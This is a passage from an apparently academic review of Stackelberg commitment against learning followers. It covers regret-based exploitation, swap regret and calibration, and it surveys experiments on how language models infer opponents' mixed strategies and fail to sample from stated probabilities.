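| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader does well only when it plays Bottom and the follower plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers Mid and the leader gets −2. If the leader commits to Bottom half the time or less, the follower's best response is Left or Right, and the leader averages at most 0. So the Stackelberg value is 0.

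Now suppose the leader plays Top for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. With ε = 0.1, a follower that always picks the action with the highest total behaves as follows.

| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Leader earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
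| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

The leader averages 0.9, and this average approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Mid is the best response throughout the second half, but it loses so much in the first half that its total catches up only in the last round. If the follower uses Hedge with the standard learning rate, it switches less sharply, but the leader still averages about 0.79.

The follower in the table has no external regret because it earns 0 overall and no single action would have earned more. It still plays Right 4,500 times when Mid would have earned 1 each time, and the no-regret guarantee doesn't rule this out.

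Finding the best way to exploit a learner is harder than finding one that works. Deng and colleagues describe the learner's totals as a position in space that the leader steers, and leave finding the best path as an open problem. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions against a known mean-based learner, even if the leader may mix in every round. In zero-sum games, however, they find that best-responding to the learner's current mixture comes within the learner's regret of the optimum.

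### Swap regret

Swap regret is how much more a learner would have earned if it had replaced every play of each action with the best single substitute for that action. The follower in the example would have earned 4,500 more if it had played Mid each time it played Right, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

With two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. Consider a pedestrian who could replace every crossing with waiting, every wait with crossing, or both. The first change amounts to always waiting and the second to always crossing, so low external regret means that neither would gain much. Making both changes gains the sum of those two amounts, which is therefore also small.

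A leader can't earn much more than its Stackelberg value against a follower with low swap regret. If the follower has almost no swap regret, Right must be nearly a best response to the leader's average play over the rounds in which the follower played Right. The leader therefore averaged at most about its Stackelberg value in those rounds, and the same holds for the follower's other actions.

Hartline describes a standard way to build such a learner from ordinary no-regret algorithms. The learner runs one copy of Hedge for each action and follows each copy's recommendations exactly as often as it plays that copy's action. Each copy weights a round by the probability that the learner would play the copy's action in that round. The copy for Right therefore learns mostly from the rounds in which the leader plays Bottom, and soon recommends Mid. For k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the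 swap regret per round after T rounds can be as low as 2√(k ln k / T).

This protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline shows that the leader's average payoff is at most the Stackelberg value plus C times the follower's swap regret per round, where C depends on the game and can be arbitrarily large. In his example, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up while the follower plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The follower earns ε if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because any chance of Up makes Right the better response. But if the follower keeps playing Left, each time the leader plays Up the leader gains 1 and the follower loses only ε, so C is 1/ε.

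With ε = 0.01 and a learner tuned for payoffs between 0 and 1, the guaranteed swap regret falls to 0.01 per round only after about 55,000 rounds. Until then, the bound doesn't rule out the leader earning 1 every round. It takes about 5.5 million rounds for the bound to limit the leader to 0.1 per round. A learner tuned for the smaller payoffs in this game could use a faster learning rate. Still, a small margin makes a follower slow to respond correctly, whether the leader wants it to learn or is trying to exploit it.

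Lin and Chen find that the leader's possible gain is smaller than its possible loss. Against a follower with swap regret S over T rounds, the leader can exceed its Stackelberg value by at most order S/T but can fall short of it by order √(S/T). They note that the upper limit fails when the follower has private information. For example, a seller can sometimes exploit a bidder with low swap regret whose valuation is private.

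### Followers that see only their own payoffs

Hedge requires the payoff that every action would have earned, but some learners observe only the payoff of the action they took. UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithms work with this limited feedback. They add a bonus to each action's average payoff, which is larger for actions tried less often, and play the action with the highest total.

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, propose a two-phase strategy against a no-regret follower. The leader first makes a target action rewarding for the follower, then switches to a strategy that makes the same action bad for the follower and good for the leader. They prove that the leader earns more than its Stackelberg value if the follower keeps playing the target action long enough for the leader to recover its losses from the first phase.

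The test game has two actions per player. When the leader plays its first action, it earns nothing, and the follower earns 1 for choosing the target action and 0 for the alternative. When the leader plays its second action, it earns 1 if the follower chooses the target and 0 otherwise, and the follower earns 0.45 for the target and 0.55 for the alternative. Over 200,000 rounds, the two-phase leader earned 150,188 when it went back to its Stackelberg strategy after the follower escaped, while a leader that played the Stackelberg strategy throughout earned 95,009.

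This comparison is misleading. The Stackelberg value of the game is 10/11 per round, or about 181,800 in total, so neither leader reached it. The leader that played the Stackelberg strategy probably did badly because that strategy is exactly at the switching point. A leader could have earned about 170,000 without deception by playing its second action 85% of the time instead of 91%. After a first phase of 1,000 rounds, the follower stayed with the target for about 3,500 rounds, but the deception would have needed about 10,000 to break even.

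Still, if the bonus were half as large, one bad experience with the alternative at the start would keep the follower away from it for hundreds of millions of rounds, and the leader would earn 1 in nearly all of them. UCB's regret guarantee covers only payoffs drawn from a fixed distribution, so the two-action limit doesn't apply. But the strategy doesn't work well in all games. In random games with ten actions per player, it earned about 2,100 over 20,000 rounds, compared with 9,900 for the Stackelberg strategy. A follower that restarted its learning when payoffs dropped escaped within three rounds.

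### Learning the commitment from a learner

So far, the leader has known the follower's payoffs. If it doesn't, it can try different mixtures and see how the follower responds, but a follower with a long memory makes each trial slow. Suppose the car has stopped in 900 of its first 1,000 meetings, and the developer now wants to know how pedestrians respond to p = 0.4. Stops are ahead by 800, and the lead shrinks by 0.2 per meeting on average, so the tally will keep favouring the same action for about another 4,000 meetings.

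Brown and colleagues show that the number of rounds a leader needs to learn its Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based follower can grow exponentially with the number of leader actions. In their games, the follower has safe actions that let it hedge between the leader's possible moves and earn the leader nothing. A mean-based follower leaves these safe actions only when a single leader action dominates the whole record of play, so each new trial of an action has to be longer than the last by a constant factor. If each trial had to double the record, for example, testing twenty actions would make it about a million times as long. Against any follower with low swap regret, the number of rounds needed in these games grows only polynomially. Learning is also fast against algorithms whose regret is low over every stretch of rounds, because they adapt quickly when the leader changes its play.

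The follower may also mislead the leader. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a follower that behaves as if it had different payoffs and punishes play near the leader's Stackelberg strategy. The follower can do this while keeping its swap regret low, and can drive the leader away from that strategy even if the leader has correct advice about the game. A developer who sets p by trial and error has the same problem if pedestrians realise that crossing now will make the next version of the car more cautious.

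### Several learners at once

Deng and colleagues' guarantee applies to a single follower. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that it fails when two followers' payoffs depend on each other's actions. In one example, two followers each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The leader has only one action and earns 1 from one of these outcomes and 0 from the other. Both followers can have no regret and still settle permanently on the outcome that gives the leader 0.

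The leader can do worse than it would in any Nash equilibrium between the followers. In a second example, every such equilibrium gives the leader 0, but two no-regret learners repeat a cycle of three outcomes that give it 0, 0 and −1, for an average of −1/3. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee in terms of correlated equilibria, in which the followers' actions may depend on each other, as they do in this cycle. By keeping to a fixed mixture, the leader can get nearly the best payoff it could secure if the followers always settled on the correlated equilibrium worst for it. Pedestrians who meet the car one at a time don't cause this problem, but a group deciding together whether to step out might.

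### Calibrated forecasts

A follower can also forecast the leader's play and best-respond to the forecast, without a prior over types of leader. Calibrated forecasts match what happens on average, so a car stops in about 60% of the meetings for which the forecast was 60%. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) uses a weaker condition that groups forecasts by the response they lead to. In the car game, the pedestrian's average forecast over the meetings in which they wait must match how often the car stops in those meetings. The same must hold for the meetings in which they cross.

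They prove that the most a leader can earn on average against such a follower converges to the leader's Stackelberg value. The car game shows why the leader can't earn more. Pedestrians wait only when they forecast a stop with probability at least one half. If their forecasts are calibrated, the car must have stopped in at least half of the meetings where they waited, so its payoff in those meetings averages at most 1. It never earns anything when pedestrians cross.

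The argument for the lower limit again uses the distance between p and the switching point. If the car keeps to p = 0.6, every crossing follows a forecast of at most 0.5, which is too low by at least 0.1. The share of meetings in which pedestrians cross is therefore at most ten times the calibration error, or, for general p, the error divided by p − ½.

Haghtalab and colleagues also give the leader a method for learning the follower's payoffs during play, but its guarantee improves very slowly with the number of rounds, T. One term in the shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/14), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving that term takes about 16,000 times as many rounds.

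For a leader that wants to learn quickly, they recommend followers whose forecasts are calibrated over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game. Such followers are also harder to mislead. They would soon stop waiting for a car that stopped 5,000 times and then drove on 5,000 times, because their forecasts would have to be calibrated over the second half alone.

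## How well language models infer and answer a random opponent

A language model acting as a follower has no regret bound and no stated prior. It receives the rules and a transcript of earlier rounds and returns an action. It may misjudge the leader's probabilities, or it may judge them well and still choose the wrong response. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured these two errors separately. The distinction matters to a leader because a longer record can help only with the first.

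### A hidden mix in a two-action game

The team tested three models whose internals can be inspected: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In each trial, the model chose A or B against an opponent that played A with a fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. The team gave the model the payoffs and every action from up to 30 past rounds, but not the opponent's probabilities, and asked for a single letter.

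To learn what a model had inferred, the team first asked it for the opponent's most likely probabilities. They also trained a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts the opponent's true probabilities from the numbers inside the network just before it answers. They trained the probe on 2,600 games, tuned it on 600 and tested it on another 800. They call the probe's output the model's internal belief.

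The error is the difference between the estimated and the true probability of A. A follower that always guessed 50% would be off by 0.25 on average, and one that used the frequency of A over 15 rounds would be off by about 0.08. In all three models, the internal estimates were more accurate than both a random guess and the average strategy in the training data. The stated estimates were less accurate than the internal ones.

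Calling the internal estimates "beliefs" may overstate what the probe found. The team also trained a linear predictor on only the payoffs and past actions, with no access to the model, and it estimated the mix almost as well as the probe on Llama. The probe may therefore show little more than that the network stores a usable record of the opponent's past actions.

The evidence for real inference is stronger in a second task, where the prompt described two possible types of opponent and the model had to work out which one it faced. The predictor without access to the model did no better than chance, while the probe did clearly better. In one sample prompt, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%, and an ideal Bayesian would identify the type from the eight-round history about 85% of the time. Over many such games, the estimates from the larger models were right more than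 75% of the time.

Accuracy fell below 65% when each type used one mix in "red" rounds and another in "blue" rounds. It was sometimes close to chance when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to derive the strategies from them. A car that stops 80% of the time in rain and 55% in dry weather would probably be harder for these models to read than one that stops equally often in both.

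Sobotka and colleagues don't break their results down by how random the opponent was, so their study can't show whether models misread an opponent more often when it plays A half the time than when it plays A 90% of the time.

### Uneven memory and shrinking updates

After 15 rounds, the opponent's first and most recent actions were easier to recover from Llama's internal state than those in the middle. The team measured how quickly a probe learned to recover each action, which doesn't show how much the action influenced the model's decision. If that influence follows the same pattern, a follower would rely less on the leader's middle actions and so would effectively have a shorter record of the leader's play.

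Suppose a pedestrian counts 15 meetings but gives the first and last meetings four times as much weight as the others. A car with p = 0.6 then misleads them 26% of the time instead of 21%, about the same as if they had given ten meetings equal weight. The car's average return falls from −0.05 to −0.24. The human drivers described earlier had a different bias, towards an initial guess of 50%.

The prompt for the basic game mentions that players may adapt their strategies, so giving extra weight to recent rounds isn't necessarily a mistake there. That reason doesn't apply to the two-type task, whose prompt gives each type fixed probabilities. In that task, Bayes' rule also gives the exact amount by which each action should change an estimate. With the 28% and 63% types, each A should raise the log-odds of the 63% type by ln(0.63/0.28) = 0.81. The team compared the actual changes with these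 values. Llama's internal estimates moved by about the right amount at first, but by round 10 their changes were too small, and the correlation between those changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

The reputation bound assumes that the opponent updates fully on the evidence. In the earlier example, a sceptical Bayesian pedestrian needed about 94 meetings to start waiting for a car with p = 0.6. If every update is half as large as it should be, the pedestrian needs about 188. If the updates keep shrinking as the record grows, the pedestrian may never start waiting.

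In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven model configurations, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, much longer records of 100 to 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and asked them to identify the players from a list. Some players always made the same choice, and others drew each choice independently from one of 16 fixed distributions. For these players, all seven configurations were less accurate with 1,000 rounds than with 100. A standard maximum-likelihood calculation identified every player correctly at every length, so the records contained enough information to identify them.

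A model can name the wrong player and still respond correctly. In a related test, Wang and colleagues found that 42% of the wrongly identified strategies had action frequencies within 0.02 of the true strategy's. A pedestrian with an error that small would still wait for a car with p = 0.6. But the results undermine the assumption, common to all the earlier bounds, that a longer record never leaves the follower less informed.

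A model's estimates can also vary widely from the same evidence. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) reports that a language model playing a simplified form of poker put the chance of the same opponent move anywhere between 10% and 90%. Giving the model a running estimate of the opponent's style raised its average payoff from 0.78 to 0.93 in this game and from 1.44 to 2.05 in a bidding game, but made almost no difference in a dice game.

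### Good estimates, poor responses

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated that a model would have had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games if it had always chosen the best response to its own internal estimate.

Average payoffs measure the loss better than the 95% figure, because a model has room to improve even if it gives the worse action only a small probability. Llama scored 34 on a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and the best response to the true mix scores 100. The best response to its internal estimate would have scored about 97.5, so Llama lost about 2.5 points through errors in the estimate and about 63 by failing to act on it.

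In a game with two actions, random choice is right half the time, so a score of 34 corresponds to choosing the better action about 67% of the time. This percentage gives more weight to games where the choice matters more. The same pattern held when the team used the models' stated estimates.

One cause is a preference for certain letters. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was labeled B. When the team swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter A rather than the first option listed. A leader could therefore do well or badly depending on how the follower's actions were labeled.

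The team also changed the internal estimates directly by adding the probe's direction to the network's internal state. This moved the model's choices as intended in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt had a stronger effect on the choices and reduced the letter bias, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs.

These failures vary a lot with the task, so a leader can't assume that a given model has one fixed error rate. When the prompt gave only the payoffs for two possible types of opponent, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, even though this was where it estimated the type least accurately. The team suggests that the model may have responded directly to the history and the payoffs without first working out the type.

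### Newer models

The appendix covers GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning first, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in a scratchpad. Their developers don't give access to the models' internal states, so the team could test only the estimates the models stated. In almost every task, the two reasoning models were much more accurate than the others. The reasoning models' updates still drifted from Bayes' rule, but more slowly, and the letter bias mostly disappeared. GPT-5.4 mini was biased towards B.

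The team reports the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini. Acting on its own stated estimate would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, and in 28.1% in games with three. The large loss measured in Llama is therefore not common to all language models, although it partly returned when the game had a third action. All three models are older than the strongest ones now available, which may well do better.

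### What each fault costs the car

The car game shows why a leader should distinguish between the two faults. In the table below, pedestrians have a very long record of meetings, but in the third column they count only the last 15. In the last two columns they know p exactly but sometimes choose the wrong action. The 33% rate is Llama's average over random games and is used here only as an illustration.

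| Stopping probability p | No faults | Counts only the last 15 | Acts wrongly 10% of the time | Acts wrongly 33% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.40 | −0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A short memory has the same effect as a short record, so the car can respond by moving away from the switching point. Muthukumar and Sahai's method still works if the developer uses the number of meetings the follower effectively remembers instead of the total number. The loss no longer shrinks as the real record grows, because the follower forgets old meetings as new ones occur.

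If pedestrians who should wait cross with a fixed probability e, the car's average return is (1 − p)(2 − 10e). As long as e is below 20%, these mistakes reduce the return from every random policy by the same proportion, so they don't change which one is best. Above 20%, the car should always stop. A longer record or a larger margin helps only if the follower makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as a softmax follower does. Mistakes caused by a preference for the letter A may not depend on the stakes.

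The inferability gap doesn't measure the loss from followers choosing wrong actions, because those actions lower the leader's return whether followers know its strategy or have to infer it. A leader could have a gap close to zero and still earn far less than its Stackelberg value.

Karabag and colleagues' bound also stops being valid, because it assumes rational followers. It limits how much less the leader gets than it would from a rational, informed follower. For p = 0.9, the bound falls below 0.33 in the car's payoffs after about 520 observations, but a car whose pedestrians act wrongly 33% of the time would keep losing about 0.33 per meeting however many observations the pedestrians had.

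The regret argument still holds but is no longer useful. At p = 0.6, a pedestrian who crosses 33% of the time loses 0.2 per crossing, or about 660 over 10,000 meetings. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 118 over the same period. More importantly, this pedestrian's regret grows in proportion to the number of meetings, so the share of wrong responses does not have to fall.

### Agents that sample from their beliefs

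Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, is more optimistic. He studies agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In each round, the agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent, with probability equal to its current belief in it, and best-responds as if that hypothesis were true. Language models produce their output by random sampling, so Kang considers this a more realistic description of them than exact maximisation over all their beliefs at once.

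Suppose a pedestrian thinks that a car has either p = 0.6 or p = 0.4 and, given its record, assigns 90% probability to 0.6. On average they expect a stop 58% of the time, so the best response is to wait. A pedestrian who samples a hypothesis will cross one time in ten. Kang proves that the loss from sampling, as a share of the payoff range, is at most the probability that two independently sampled hypotheses differ, which is 18% here. This probability goes to zero as the pedestrian becomes certain of one hypothesis.

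A committed leader may lose little when the follower samples. If the car has p = 0.6 and the pedestrian starts with equal belief in both hypotheses, a pedestrian who samples crosses about 17 times on average, even if the game never ends. A pedestrian who always best-responds to the full belief, and tosses a coin when indifferent, crosses 12.5 times on average.

Kang's main theorem is about several learning agents rather than one learner and one committed leader. If all the agents learn to predict each other and eventually respond almost optimally to their predictions, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The theorem uses the "grain of truth" assumption from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), which requires that an agent's prior never give probability zero to something that can happen. The reputation model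 meets this requirement by giving the commitment type a 1% chance.

A pedestrian who believes that every car either always stops or never stops fails the condition. A car with p = 0.6 will soon produce both actions, which is impossible under either hypothesis, so the pedestrian can no longer update with Bayes' rule. But the condition isn't always necessary for learning a single probability. A pedestrian who considers every p between 0 and 1 equally likely gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 60%, yet their forecast still converges to 0.6.

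In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) test algorithms that aren't language models. One describes an opponent as a mixture of strategies from a library. In simplified poker, when a mixture could represent the opponent, the loss from misjudging the opponent fell within 110 games to less than 1% of the loss from assuming uniformly random play. When no mixture could represent the opponent, the library methods did no better than that assumption on recorded games. A second algorithm, which needs no library, improved with more data.

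### Games without a safe pure action

Kang's theorem excludes games, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which no player can protect itself by committing to a pure action. These are the games in which mixing matters most for self-protection.

Kang describes the exclusion as covering games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, but the formal condition excludes fewer games. The car game has no such equilibrium and still qualifies, because the car can secure a payoff of 0 by always stopping. Even so, convergence to equilibrium could leave the car with 0, the same payoff it earns without commitment.

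Another of Kang's results covers agents that predict the opponent's single most likely next action and respond to that. It requires every player to choose deterministically, and Kang notes that the argument fails against opponents that randomize. In the car game with a jaywalking fine of 1.6, the switching point is 0.2, so pedestrians should wait for a car that drives on with probability p = 0.4, and the car would earn 1.20. But a pedestrian who responds only to the car's most likely action, which is to stop, crosses, and the car averages −4.80. Better estimates of p don't help, because this pedestrian changes their response at p = 0.5 whatever the fine is.

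### The experiments with Qwen

Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B against copies of itself in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about sales promotions. Each run had at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 over 20 runs per game. He compared having the model answer directly without reasoning, prompting it to predict the next action and then respond, and using the sampling procedure.

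Agents that used prediction or sampling reached actions consistent with some equilibrium 100% of the time in all five games. Agents that answered directly did so every time in four games and never in the fifth. Kang then described a particular cooperative pattern in the prompt and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it. The sampling agents followed it at least 99.5% of the time, and the others never did. When the agents also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, the sampling agents still followed the pattern 73% to 79% of the time, compared with at most 15% for the others.

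These results are consistent with Sobotka and colleagues' finding that Llama responded poorly, because Qwen doesn't have to choose the response itself. It only picks a label for the opponent's strategy from a short list. The sampling procedure then simulates candidate strategies against the labelled one and selects the candidate that earns the most.

The experiments also don't test whether Qwen can infer a random leader's strategy. Kang justifies his learning assumption with a menu of deterministic strategies, each of which can be ruled out by a single unexpected action. A car that stops with probability p = 0.6 has only a 0.6% chance of stopping in ten meetings in a row, so its actions would soon rule out "always stops" and eventually any other fixed pattern.

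### A missing experiment

No published study appears to vary a leader's randomness and measure how well language-model followers respond. Several studies come close. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had a model watch rock-paper-scissors players whose strategies ranged from a single repeated choice to uniform randomness, but the model only forecast and didn't play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) had models play 300-round games against 15 kinds of bot, but designed the bots so that a player who tracked their patterns could fully exploit them. *Do Language Models Mix?* asks models to produce random play rather than read an opponent's.

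Researchers could answer part of the question with the data from Sobotka and colleagues, since the opponents cover the whole range of probabilities and the payoffs put the switching point in many different places. When comparing more and less random opponents, they would have to use games with similar margins. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of the switching point for an effect of randomness.

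## Whether language models follow the mixed strategies they are given

All the results so far assume that the leader draws each action independently from a fixed distribution. Ordinary software can do this with a random number generator, but a language model that is only told to stop 60% of the time generally can't. Most models tested take the more likely action almost every time, so the car would stop at every meeting and earn 0 instead of 0.80.

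### Instructions to choose at random

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The task had no opponent and no payoffs, so the models only had to carry out the instruction. Foster used nine probabilities between 1% and 99%, started each decision in a new conversation, and varied the letters and their order. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have downloadable weights, while Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial. The commercial models are the small, cheap ones in their makers' ranges, though Foster calls them frontier models, and larger models may behave differently.

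When the models reasoned before answering and the two probabilities were unequal, four of the six chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 if it had followed the instruction. Nemotron chose it in 46 of 3,840, compared with an expected 666. Across the nine probabilities, the models' average errors ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. Always choosing the more likely letter would give an average error of 15.4 points, even if each letter were chosen exactly half the time when the probabilities were equal.

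Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first. Foster's keyword search suggests that Gemma 4 reported the result of an imagined draw in about two thirds of its reasoning texts, but Gemma 4 never answered with the less likely letter.

Earlier models had the same problem. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45% and got it in 2 of 100 calls. All eight models they tested switched abruptly from almost never giving an answer to almost always giving it as its stated probability passed 50%. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and got A in all 200 calls. The answer changed to B when they swapped the two probabilities, so the instruction did affect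 the output. When they asked for the probabilities instead of a draw, the model described the requested distributions almost perfectly. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it.

Always taking the likelier action can also make the car less cautious than instructed. With a jaywalking fine of 1.6, the switching point is 0.2, and a car that stops with p = 0.4 earns 1.20 from pedestrians who know its policy. A model that was given this instruction but always took the likelier action would never stop, so pedestrians would cross and the car would average −8. Because this car doesn't randomise, pedestrians could correctly infer its policy after one meeting, but it wouldn't be the policy its developer chose.

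### Why temperature is not a mixed strategy

A language model's output does involve chance. At each step, the model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If there are only two possible answers and their scores differ by g, the higher-scoring one comes up with probability

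1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

For a 70/30 split, the gap g divided by the temperature T has to be 0.85. Jang and colleagues found gaps from 3.75 to more than 16 in GPT-4o. A gap of 14 would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the less likely answer would come up about once in 1,100 calls. A gap of 3.75 would require a temperature of 4.4, so no single setting works for every instruction.

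Raising the temperature also pulls every choice towards 50/50, whatever probability the developer wants. It can't correct a model that favours the wrong action. When Nemotron answered immediately, it chose the named letter 56% of the time, although the instruction gave that letter a probability of 1%. Because the setting applies to every word, high temperatures can also make replies invalid. At T = 1.5, about 15% of Qwen3.8's replies in Foster's tests were invalid. Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum of 2, but the abrupt switch at 50% remained.

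A developer might instead tell the model to think of a random number and act on it. But when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls. If a car picked its number this way and stopped on 6 or less, which should give p = 0.6, it would stop at most 3% of the time and average nearly −8.

### How training affects randomness

Much of the problem appears to come from the training that turns a text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-following versions on five target distributions. They measured error by total variation distance, which for two actions is the difference between either action's actual and requested probability. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In OLMo-2, a model whose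 makers have released every training stage, the error grew at each stage after the base model. More training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how much this hurts a model in play. Their opponent in rock-paper-scissors could see the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost, on average. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, and for Meta's own assistant version, the difference was 50. The assistant versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. Base models are still poor leaders, since all three that Jang and colleagues tested failed on the two more complicated distributions.

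Training can also bring a model's choices closer to the target probabilities. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) has the model make a batch of draws and gives each draw a reward of 2(q − f), where q is the target probability of its outcome and f is that outcome's frequency among the other draws. Suppose the model should stop 60% of the time and drive on otherwise, but it stops in 50 of 64 draws. Each stop then gets 2(0.6 − 49/63) = −0.36, and each decision to drive on gets 2(0.4 − 13/63) = 0.39, so the model learns to drive on more often.

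They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, a large improvement but still about eight times the target. On kinds of distribution not used in training, the typical remaining distance from the target was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also needs some variety in the model's initial draws. The training algorithm compares draws within a batch, so if all 64 are stops, they get the same reward and provide no training signal.

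### Fixed choices that look random

A model can split its actions evenly without choosing at random in any single case. Foster also had the models play a game against an unnamed participant. In one version, the model's two actions were equally attractive, and Gemma 4, in one of the two roles, always chose the action the prompt listed first, across 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so the overall split was exactly 50/50. Similarly, when told to choose a letter half the time, Gemini chose it 35% of the time if it came first and 67% if it came second, so its overall rate was 51%, close to the half it was told to aim for.

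The language of the prompt can have the same effect. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Kimi-K2.5 was asked for a random integer from −10 to 10, its answers were spread fairly evenly if the prompt was in English but collapsed completely if it was in Chinese.

The prompt works like the exact distance in Karabag and colleagues' example, where a deterministic car looks random to a pedestrian who can't judge the distance finely enough. Suppose the car's software writes one of two prompts based on the road layout, and the model always stops on the first and never on the second. If 60% of meetings use the first prompt, a pedestrian who can't tell the layouts apart sees a car with p = 0.6 and waits, and the car earns 0.80. A pedestrian who works out the connection between layout and stopping waits on the first layout and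 crosses on the second, and the car averages −3.20.

Such a car may also be harder to read than its stochasticity level would imply, because its actions needn't be independent. If the layout changes only once every ten meetings, a hundred meetings contain ten independent draws, and the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.15 instead of 0.05. A frequency-counting pedestrian who settles ties with a coin toss would misread the car about 27% of the time, compared with 2% if the car drew independently at every meeting. Karabag and colleagues' error formula assumes independent draws, so it would greatly underestimate the error.

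The policy can also change while the model stays the same. If the car moves to a district where only 40% of meetings use the first prompt, its stopping probability drops below the switching point, and everyone who relies on the old record will misjudge the car. A developer could accidentally cause the same change by rewriting the prompt.

Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity when they had GPT-4o answer survey questions as a range of imaginary people. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing from call to call brought the answers 21% closer to those of real respondents, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A car's developer could also vary prompts randomly, but that requires a random number generator, which could instead choose the action directly.

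### Alternation and quotas

Seeing its earlier choices can help a model match the stated probability more closely overall. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a list of its previous ones. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time. They achieved this balance by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas independent draws would switch half the time.

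All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's. Independent draws would produce this even split in only about 12 of 48 sequences. When the stated probability was one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences. When the probabilities were unequal, the commercial models mostly kept choosing the likelier letter, even when shown the list.

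Yang and Zhang found a similar pattern when they asked for several answers in one reply. The first answer was almost always the more likely option, and later answers compensated. When they asked for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1", most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than the 35% expected by chance. The assistant models in West and Potts's study likewise avoided repeating digits in random sequences, as people tend to.

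Like strict alternation, a quota makes the leader's frequency easy to estimate but also its next action easier to predict. If the quota requires five of each action in ten choices, the observed frequency is exactly one half, whereas the frequency from ten independent draws would have a standard error of 0.16.

A car might stop half the time overall but do the opposite of what it did last time in 90% of meetings. A pedestrian who knows this waits after the car has driven on and crosses after it has stopped. The car then averages −3.50, whereas it would earn 1 if it chose independently each time at the same frequency and pedestrians broke the tie between waiting and crossing in its favour. The pattern is also quick to detect, since six or seven meetings are enough on average to favour it over a fair coin by ten to one, while telling p = 0.51 from p = 0.49 takes thousands.

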